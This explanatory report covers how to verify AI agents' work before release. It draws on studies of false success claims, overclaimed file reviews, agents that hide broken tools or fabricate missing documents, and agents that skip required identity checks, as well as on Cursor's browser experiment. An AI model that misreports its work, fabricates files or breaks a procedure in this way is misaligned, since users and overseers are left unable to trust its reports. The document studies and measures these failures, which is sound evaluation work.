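# Independent verification of AI-produced work before release: verifiers, receipts and unsupported claims of success

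## What does it mean to verify AI-produced work before release?

Verifying AI-produced work means checking a particular piece of work, such as a code change, a refund, a contract review or a research draft, before anyone relies on it. This is separate from certifying a model or a company. An AI agent ends its run with a message about what it did, written by the same model that did the work. The message is often accurate, but readers can't tell from its wording whether it is, so the work itself needs checking.

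A developer on an online forum described giving a web agent a username and password and asking it to log in to a practice website. The agent entered both and clicked the Login button, and the page then showed a "Logout" link. In its note for the next step, the agent correctly cited that link as evidence of a successful login. It then clicked the link, which ended the session and brought back the "Login" link. The agent's final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." No error appeared at any point. This is one person's test on a model that the provider has since withdrawn, so it does little more than illustrate how an agent can wrongly report success.

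The example separates three things that are easy to confuse. The *completion claim* is the producer's statement that all or part of a task is done, which here is the closing sentence about the Login link. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls and tool results, and here it ends with a click on Logout. The *environment state* is what is true in the system the agent acted on, whatever the agent writes about it. Here, no session was open. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

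A careful reader of the trajectory would have caught the failure in the login run, because the trajectory includes the click that caused it. But if a payment tool returns "OK" for a refund that the payment system later drops, the trajectory looks perfect and only the payment system's own records show the problem.

### From producer to release gate

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called a *harness*, gives it instructions, some memory and a set of *tools*, which are functions such as "run this command", "click this element" or "issue a refund". When the model writes a tool call, the harness executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes its closing message. The model and harness together make an *agent*, and Anthropic notes that any test of an agent tests both.

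The *producer* is the model or agent that did the work. A *verifier* is whatever checks the work and returns a verdict: a program, a person, a model or some combination. A *model judge* is a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifier as a function $V(g, \tau) \to r$, which takes the user's goal $g$ and the agent's trajectory $\tau$ and returns a result $r$. In the simplest design, $r$ is a single bit, success or failure. The paper's own verifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent carried out the task, a yes or no on whether the user's goal was reached, and a report that locates each failure in the run. The score and the yes-or-no result can differ. For example, an agent that finds the right product and then reaches a login page it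 has no password for gets a full score for execution but a no on the goal, because the product is not in the user's cart.

Anthropic has used this kind of division of labour in its own engineering. For coding sessions lasting several hours, it settled on three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator.

The verdict goes to a *release gate*, the step at which work is released, held back or sent to a person. Code changes and reports usually have this step already, because they remain drafts until someone merges or sends them. Refunds and emails are harder to check before release, because executing the tool call is the release. They have to be checked before the harness executes the call, or while the call's effect is held in a pending state. A verifier may also request *receipts*, which are records made outside the producer's control showing that a particular action happened with particular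 inputs and outputs.

### One refund request, four endings

In an invented example, a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken, asks for a $40 refund, and asks the shop to check two earlier orders for duplicate charges. The shop's rules require the agent to confirm the customer's identity before it moves any money.

Suppose an agent says it has processed a refund, but the refunds table has no entry for it. This is a *false success*, a claim that a task is complete when the environment state shows it is not. The term comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which reports false successes in 3% to about 76% of failed runs, depending on the setting.

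Now suppose the refund is also missing, but the agent writes that the payment system refused it and that a colleague will take over. This is an *honest failure*. The customer hasn't received the refund in either case, but now knows to keep asking. But of the 1,730 failed customer-service runs that Advani classified by their last message, 361 fitted neither description or fitted both. A message could fit both if the agent confirmed one change and handed the rest to a human.

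In another run, the refund goes through, and the agent adds that it checked both earlier orders and found no duplicate charge. The trajectory shows that it opened only one of them. This is an *overclaim*, a report of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. It would still be an overclaim if there were no duplicate charge. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, chose this criterion because it requires no guess about intent and no judgment on whether the delivered work is right. They also distinguish overclaims from omissions. If the agent had left the unopened order out of its message, the customer would be about as badly informed, but the message would contain no false statement.

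Finally, the agent refunds the right amount to the right card, checks both orders and describes all of it accurately, but never confirms who is asking. The database is still correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a *corrupt success*: the right end state, reached by breaking the required procedure. The paper also counts misstating the company's policy or the customer's data as a violation, even when every database entry ends up correct. A log of tool calls is not enough to find these cases because it does not contain the rule. In the paper's flight-rebooking example, the auditor needs the airline's policy to know whether the quoted fee was right, and the dialogue to know whether the customer had agreed before the agent changed the booking.

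Advani points out that a run cannot be both a false success and a corrupt success, because a false success requires a wrong end state and a corrupt success requires a correct one. Either kind of run may or may not include an overclaim. An agent that reports a refund without calling the refund tool produces both a false success and an overclaim. If the agent calls the tool, receives "OK" and reports the refund, but the payment system then drops it, the run is a false success without an overclaim, because nothing in the agent's record contradicts its report.

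### Did it happen, is it correct, does it help?

"Verified" can mean at least three things. A verifier may check whether the reported actions happened by comparing the claim with the trajectory or with receipts. It may check whether the result is correct by comparing the environment state with a specification, such as an expected database row or a test suite. Or it may check whether the result meets the user's need, which the specification only partly captures. Anthropic sketches a grading scheme for a refund task that uses all these kinds of evidence. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another check confirms that the agent made the required tool calls, including one to verify identity and one to issue a refund of at most 100 dollars. A model with a rubric judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy.

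A result can be wrong even when every logged action took place, as with the clicks in the login run. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in collections of files, asked agents to review the files, and recorded which ones each agent opened. In runs where the agent opened every file, it still failed to report the planted defect in 342 of 1,055 checks, about 32%. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, so some of those misses are probably due to skimming. A verifier that checked only whether the agent had opened each file would have passed all of these runs.

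A correct result does not always serve the user either. In one case from Cao and colleagues, an agent built on the model Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to exactly the flights the benchmark expected and received full marks. But it had told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m., while the airline data in its own trajectory gave 11 p.m., so the customer would have waited an extra six hours at the airport.

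The same gap appears in code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. A patch passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or a machine had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that had been merged years before.

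Some rejections concerned style and project conventions, but in others the patch did not fix the issue or broke unrelated code, so the tests had passed incorrect patches. The agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The proportion rejected may well be different today, but passing the tests would still not be the same as being fit to merge.

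An evaluation can also fail a good result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working on a simulated flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole gave the user a better solution than the one the benchmark expected, but the run failed the evaluation as written.

So someone has to decide what the user needs, and that decision is built into the verifier. Rosset and colleagues asked "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" and then had to define what such a user would accept. Under their definition, it is acceptable to round 5.95 dollars to 6, or to book a table through a different website unless the request ruled that out, but adding a warranty that nobody asked for counts as a failure. These choices are sensible, but a verifier built on stricter ones would return different verdicts on the same runs.

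### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Measuring a verifier requires work whose true status is already known, either from human reviewers or from a program that compares the work with the expected end state. Here is an invented set of 100 pieces of work.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Failed work | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

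The *false positive rate* is the share of failed work that the verifier passes, here 12 of 30, or 40%. The *false negative rate* is the share of good work that it rejects, here 7 of 70, or 10%. It is easy to lower one rate by raising the other. When Rosset and colleagues replaced the model inside an older judge with a newer one, the false positive rate on 140 human-labeled web-agent runs fell from 45% to 10%, but the false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

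*Precision* is the share of passed work that is good, here 63 of 75, or 84%. Unlike the two error rates, it depends on the producer as well as the verifier. If a weaker producer makes only 30 good pieces in 100, the same verifier, at the same error rates, will pass 27 good pieces and 28 failed ones, and precision will drop to 49%.

Usage of these terms varies. A METR appendix uses "false positive rate" for a question about what share of test-passing patches the maintainers would merge, which is precision in the sense above. When a detector is meant to flag bad work, as in Advani, a "positive" is a flag, so precision is the share of flagged runs that are false successes.

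Raw agreement with the truth is 81% in the table, which sounds better than it is, since a verifier that passed everything would score 70%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.81, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The verifier passes 75% of the work and 70% of the work is good, so two unrelated sets of labels with those proportions would both say "good" with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both say "failed" with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. That makes $p_e$ = 0.60 and kappa 0.21 / 0.40, or about 0.53. The verifier that passes everything gets 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, but that is the wrong standard for messy tasks because people do not reach it either. When Rosset and colleagues had human annotators judge whether web agents had succeeded, the annotators' kappa with one another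 was only 0.53 to 0.57.

Some verifiers return a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and these are usually measured by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. If a detector gives two failed runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs of a failed and a good run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank good work as more suspicious than bad. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, but a release gate needs one, so AUROC gives little indication of how much failed work will get through until a threshold is set and the errors on either side of it are counted.

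## How often do agents claim success that their work does not support?

Measured rates range from under 1% of runs to more than half, depending on the task, the model and which runs the researchers count. In simulated airline and retail customer service, about one run in ten ends with the agent presenting a failed task as done. In long file reviews, more than half of all runs end with a report that falsely claims a complete review or fails to disclose that some files went unread. Most headline figures in the studies are higher than these because they are percentages of only the runs that went wrong.

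### Failed tasks reported as done

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer or a phone company. When a run ends, a program compares the state of the environment with the expected state, so the agent's wording does not affect whether the run counts as failed. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 runs failed.

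Advani separated false successes from honest failures by searching the agent's last message in each failed run for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions. A failed run was a false success if its last message contained a claim and no admission. Advani found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, besides the 361 unclear runs mentioned earlier.

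Searching for phrases is crude, but it agreed with human labels on 91.5% of the 200 runs that Advani checked by hand. The check excluded unclear runs, where agreement would probably have been lower. The phrases also don't show which action the agent meant. If an agent cancels one booking, overlooks a second and writes that the booking "has been cancelled", the run counts as a false success even though the sentence is true. So the label means that the agent presented the request as resolved when the task had failed. Some of these agents may have been mistaken about a detail.

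False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail (the paper also gives 48%), but only 3% in telecom, or 15 of 442 failures. Only the agent can change the system in the airline and retail domains. In telecom, the simulated user can also check the system's state, so the user can object if an agent wrongly says that the phone works.

One telecom domain cannot prove that a second checker causes such a large drop, and Advani offers the effect as a hypothesis. Telecom tasks involve troubleshooting a device, with different tools and different ways for a conversation to end. The wording also differs, and several of Advani's phrases concern refunds, returns and cancellations, which suit airline and retail service better. Missed phrases probably do not explain the whole gap, since the share would reach only about 21% even if every unclear telecom run were a false success.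 Any of the other differences might explain it, though. A proper test would run the same tasks twice, once with a user who can check the system and once with a user who cannot.

The rate of false success reports varied almost as much between models as between domains. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The two Claude models were at roughly 30% to 35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at roughly 40% to 50%. These are shares of each model's own failures, so they cannot be used to rank the models by how many false reports a customer would receive. A model that fails twice as often as another with the same share produces twice as many false reports.

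Advani's second dataset doesn't require interpreting an agent's wording. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". Advani included only the two agent designs that wrote "fail" at least once, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. Advani also left out runs that stopped without an entry.

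The AppWorld models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, and the 75.8% applies to only two designs. It confirms that false success occurs even when no one has to interpret an agent's prose, but it does not estimate the rate for current agents. Comparing it with the tau2-bench figures would not show a trend, because both the tasks and the agents differ.

### Unfinished reviews reported as complete

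A refund either exists in the database or it doesn't. In a long review, an agent can do part of the work and then write as though it had done all of it. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, released in September 2026, to measure this on tasks that an agent could finish. It has five file-review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a check of infrastructure configuration (100 files)
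- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a review of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next work period, drawn from its backlog (519 files)

The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to state how it had scoped its review. Eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, ran in their companies' command-line tools. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

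The researchers measured coverage without using a model. A file counted as *touched* if a tool's output contained one line unique to it, even if a search just happened to print that line. Lines read by *subagents*, helper agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the work, also counted. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They read every unique line in only 19.3% of all runs, and they read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file.

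Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the 774 incomplete reviews, using each agent's final message, its saved report and a list of the files it had and had not touched. By its labels, the agent admitted the gap in 152 reviews (19.6%) and explicitly claimed coverage it did not have in 409 (52.8%). In the other 213 (27.5%), the agent made no such claim but did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, which gives their figure of 80.4%.

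In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but it had touched only one. Omissions can be harder to notice. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and the model did not say in its report that it had left 85 files unread.

This judge's task was easier than deciding whether a customer's request succeeded, a task at which Advani found model judges unreliable. It only had to compare a report with a list of the files the agent had touched. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, so they barely affect the 80.4% figure. But repetition only tests consistency, so it would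 not detect a judge that is consistently too strict.

The "touched" rule is lenient, so it undercounts overclaims. An agent that touches every file is never counted as overclaiming, even if it claims to have read everything. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 files but had seen only 57% of the lines, and the run counted as fully covered. Some readers, however, would object to calling omissions misleading, since a targeted search can be a reasonable way to review a large collection. For them, the relevant figure is the 52.8% of incomplete runs with an explicit false claim.

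The choice also changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate, 59.0% of its incomplete runs, all of them explicit overclaims. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9%. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest misleading rate, 96.2%.

All these rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also keep the files private to prevent future models from training on them, so anyone who wants to repeat the exact measurement needs their approval.

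Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects (720 of 1,237 checks), compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs with an undisclosed gap in coverage missed 42.0%.

The runs that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. An honest report let the user know that there were files left to check, but it did not come with a better review. How much the agent read mattered far more to finding defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when their tools had returned all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing.

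### Tasks that cannot be done

An agent that skips files may not have kept track of them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested a simpler situation, in which something blocks the task and the agent usually gets an error or finds nothing. They use "upward deception" for what happens when a subordinate, here the agent, hides a failure from a superior, here the user. Their definition compares two judgments of success:

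$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

As before, $g$ is the user's goal and $\tau$ is the agent's trajectory. $R_f$ is the agent's final report, and the function $\Phi$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds only when the report looks like a success and the trajectory shows a failure.

The researchers wrote 200 tasks of five types and ran them on 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 also judged the answers. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

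| What blocks the task | Runs that do not disclose it | Runs that fabricate the requested file |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | – |
| The file lacks the needed information | 76.4% | – |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar file lies next to it | 53.6% (answer taken from the other file) | – |
| There is no download tool | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The document to download does not exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

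In the last two rows, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. The judge counted a run as honest if the agent's answer or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic.

The second row is weaker evidence of concealment than the others. Some of those files were only incomplete or ambiguous, so an agent that gave a definite answer may have thought the file supported it.

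The models again varied widely. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 failed to disclose the problem in 27.5% of runs and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but failed to disclose the broken tool in 62.5% of runs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Every task was impossible, so the rates measure what agents do once they are blocked. To estimate how often users would encounter this behaviour, one would also need to know how often tools break and files go missing in ordinary work.

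### Reports from real use

Measuring how often developers run into false reports requires records of real work rather than laboratory tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded from September 2024 to April 2026. It looks for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 extracted candidates and then rejected nearly half in a second pass, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

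Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent says that a feature works or that a deployment succeeded, and the developer replies that it didn't. In about 28% of these cases, the agent also claimed to have met a condition set by the developer when it visibly had not.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, which could appear in at most 18% of sessions. The share of sessions with a false report could still be higher, because the data omit false reports that developers missed or fixed without objecting in the chat. The logs also come from people who chose to make them public, so they may not represent company projects.

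Over the period, complaints became rarer per developer message, while false reports made up a growing share of them. Because complaints as a whole became rarer, false reports may not have become more common. Part of the growth in their share may also come from a shift towards command-line sessions later in the period. False reports were 26.66% of episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in sessions inside a code editor. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either.

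Outside coding, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund. The mismatches were noted in a qualitative review, which shows that the problem occurs in such work but not how often.

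AI companies have data that outsiders lack, and they publish some of it in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model before release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and in its card for Opus 5 Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. These cards don't show whose model overclaims more, because a score on a company's own tests can't be compared with a category of behaviour in coding traffic.

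In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows system prompts that instruct it to assert something it knows to be false. Those prompts request the false statement, whereas agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed without being asked to, so a model could do badly in one situation and well in the other.

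Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic said that the model behind them performed as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). That statement does not establish how the model did on completion claims. The independent studies above did not test any of these newer models, so the rates they found may be too high or too low for them.

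### The same runs, counted differently

Advani reports enough counts to calculate unsupported claims of success both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs that went wrong, and so do Smyth and colleagues.

| Setting | What is counted | Share of runs that went wrong | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail service | False success | 47% of failed runs | 10% |
| Telecom service | False success | 3% of failed runs | 0.4% |
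| AppWorld, two older agent designs | "Success" recorded for a failed task | 76% of failed runs with an entry | 41% |
| File reviews | Explicit overclaim | 53% of incomplete runs | 36% |
| File reviews | Explicit overclaim or omission | 80% of incomplete runs | 55% |

How often a user will receive a misleading report is measured by the share of all runs, which depends on the agent's ability as well as its honesty. To see how an agent reports work that has fallen short, we need the share of failed or incomplete runs. Airline and retail agents succeeded in 78% of runs, so a rate of 47% among failed or incomplete runs amounts to 10% of all runs.

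The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in a separate experiment on delegation. Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the same five tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs. In half of the runs the agent had to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in the other half it had to do everything itself. Delegation improved the work. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

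With delegation, the share of incomplete reviews that came with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%. Across all runs, the share of misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30%. A user who delegates will receive fewer misleading reports but is less likely to be warned when a review is incomplete. The rise to 93.8% is hard to interpret because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the remaining ones may have been different from the start.

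Someone who reads "the task is done" also needs to know how often such claims are false. The two AppWorld designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records (about 71%) were wrong. In airline and retail service, about 12% of claims would be false if every successful run also ended with a claim of completion. In OverclaimBench, 409 runs falsely claimed a full review, and only 366 runs touched every file. Even if all 366 claimed a full review, more than half of the unqualified claims of full coverage were false.

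### Why agents overclaim

None of these measures requires an intent to deceive. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they define it as a mismatch between the agent's report and its trajectory, and do not assume that the model has learned to be malicious. Some of their logs show that the agent had the relevant information. In one case, a script printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose. The failure was therefore visible to the agent, but the log does not establish why it gave a dose anyway.

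#### Training that rewards apparent success

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, or cannot check all of the work, a confident report on a half-finished review may score as well as a report on a finished one, and one that states what is unfinished may score worse. Training would then push the model towards reporting unfinished work as complete.

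Smyth and colleagues also describe how this can happen with an accurate grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward. The difference appears only after training, when a task is long or tedious.

The most direct support comes from OpenAI. By Smyth and colleagues' account, the company attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think such training probably explains why GPT-5 always disclosed when a document did not exist. If so, the training did not make the models disclose every kind of failure. GPT-5 still usually hid that a reading tool was broken, and the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6%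 of their incomplete file reviews.

If agents claim completion because the work takes a lot of effort, false claims should become more common as tasks get harder, but the evidence for this is mixed. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, the share of failures reported as success fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, against 37 for those that admitted failure, so they were stopping early on work that took fairly little effort. The AppWorld models are old, and cheating is a broader category than false success, so both findings may be right. A direct test would require training two otherwise identical models with different graders, which none of these studies did.

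#### Lost context

A model can only use text in its *context window*, the limited amount it can process at once. In a long run, early instructions or results may drop out, and the agent may then write its report without them. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make this unlikely. The largest collection of files would fill 76% of the smallest window among the proprietary models, and the other four collections would fill at most 27%. These figures count only the files, so an agent that reread files many times could still have run short of space on the largest task. The researchers do not rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models.

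Tang and colleagues identified lost context as a cause in 4.30% of all episodes from real coding sessions. They could not determine the cause of 48% of false reports, because they could tell from the logs that the report was wrong but not how the agent had arrived at it. Lost context could be more common among false reports than among episodes overall.

Delegation can create a similar gap even when the context window isn't full. The main agent may see only a subagent's summary, and if the summary doesn't mention the skipped files, the main agent doesn't know to disclose them. This could help explain why incomplete reviews came with fewer warnings when delegation was required. But it cannot be the main cause of misleading reviews, because about 81% of incomplete reviews were misleading when agents worked alone.

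#### Careless summarising

An agent may also write the usual report for such a task without checking it against what it did. Smyth and colleagues saw something like this when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, which removed the error it should have reported. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step visibly had none.

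Advani describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Before falsely reporting success, the model generated reasons why its action should have worked but did not check the state of the system. Longer reasoning does not help if the model uses it to defend a conclusion.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so careless rounding up of nearly complete reviews does not explain all the overclaims. Plain carelessness should also lead agents to understate their work. OverclaimBench cannot show whether they do so as often as they overstate it, because it labels every fully covered run automatically, whatever the report says.

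#### Instructions and tools that leave no room for failure

This explanation has better experimental support than the others because Guo and colleagues tested several features of the task. Many of their file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. An honest answer is harder to give when the list has no option for "I could not open the file." When they removed the format requirement, the share of runs that did not report the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

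Removing the follow-up task after the download had a smaller effect. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus hid the failed download in 70.0% of runs without the follow-up task, compared with 90.0% with it, while GLM-4.5's rate hardly changed. None of the three models fabricated fewer files.

Guo and colleagues also suggest that agents treat errors too lightly because an error message usually arrives as one more line of text among many. Telling the agent not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment in the file-reading tasks, for example from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. The version that Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. This tool reduced the share of runs that hid a broken reading tool from 92.5% to 25.0%, and fabrication of nonexistent documents from 62.5% to 27.5%. But when the agent had no way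 to download a file, it still failed to say so in 87.5% of runs, compared with 97.5% without the reporting tool.

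## What has happened when claims were published before they were checked?

In the studies above, researchers compared agents' reports with a known result. In several public cases, an organisation announced a result or released the work first, and outsiders checked it afterwards, sometimes within days. How much they could establish depended on what the organisation had published with its claim. These cases show which check was missing, but they can't show how often released work is faulty, because they include only work that someone was willing to check.

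### Cursor's web browser

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. On 14 January 2026 it published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post by one of its engineers, Wilson Lin, about running hundreds of agents on a single project. Lin reported that he had asked the agents to build a web browser from scratch, and that in close to a week they wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The post showed screenshots and linked to the code. Lin concluded that hundreds of agents could make "real progress on ambitious projects".

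Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, went a little further on X, writing that the agents had built, without any human intervention, a browser that "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that his post had over 6 million views.

Lin did not mention in his post whether the browser's published code compiled, passed automated checks or needed review. He did write that the new code for another project, a change of framework in Cursor's own editor, was passing automated checks and still needed careful review.

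#### The outside check

Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser. The agents had written it in Rust, which must be compiled before it can run, and any compile error stops the build. The build failed with 34 errors and 94 warnings. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) also checked the project's continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run when someone submits a change. Several recent runs on the main branch had failed, and recent changes had been merged despite failing. embedding-shapes then went through the latest 100 commits, or saved changes, and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly.

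That is strong evidence about the code people could download that week, but weaker evidence about the whole project. The history contained nearly 30,000 commits, and Lin later put the system's peak at about 1,000 an hour. At that speed, 100 commits would cover six minutes of work. embedding-shapes also suspected that the agents had never run the compiler. This was probably wrong, since Lin later described hundreds of agents compiling at once and overloading the disk. An outsider could not have known this in January, because Cursor had not named a working version or given build instructions.

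Both problems were gone by 19 January. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI tools, followed the new build instructions on his Mac and got a working browser window. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a commentary with the same title as Lin's post, describes pages that were legible and mostly correct. But the tab name was garbled, a huge plus icon floated near Google's search button, and the browser drew one closing quotation mark several times when it displayed his blog. Willison took these faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

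Lin then showed him the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. All three were usable but a little slow, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work yet because an agent had switched it off while others were still building its engine.

The interview also qualified the phrase "from scratch". The agents had copied in and modified Taffy, an existing library that calculates two common kinds of page layout. One agent had added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because the project's own wasn't ready. Lin said he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves.

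| | Statement | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Agents wrote over a million lines in about a week | The code is public, but the running time rests on Cursor's account |
| Claimed | They built the browser from scratch | Partly true, since some components came from existing libraries |
| Claimed | They worked without human intervention | Lin says nobody could steer a run once it had started, but his team revised the instructions between runs |
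| Claimed by Truell | The browser "kind of works" | True of the version that Willison built |
| Implied | The published code was a working prototype | False of the version that embedding-shapes tried |

Willison's build came after the fixes, so it supports Truell's claim but doesn't show that the code worked on the day Cursor announced it. embedding-shapes noted that the company's post never explicitly called the browser functional.

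#### Why the agents left broken code in place

Cursor's system had a verifier, at least in Lin's first account. A judge agent ended each cycle of work by deciding whether the agents should continue. But work can be progressing well enough to continue even when the code doesn't compile. Lin had also tried an "integrator" agent for quality control and dropped it, because hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent to let their changes through.

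In his follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin instead places the judge in an earlier design and writes that he removed it to keep the system simple, since agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The lead agent then had to plan, assign, review and merge the work and decide when it was finished, and it began to claim completion too early. The final design has planners and workers but no judge. The two accounts leave it unclear whether a judge was still running during the week in question.

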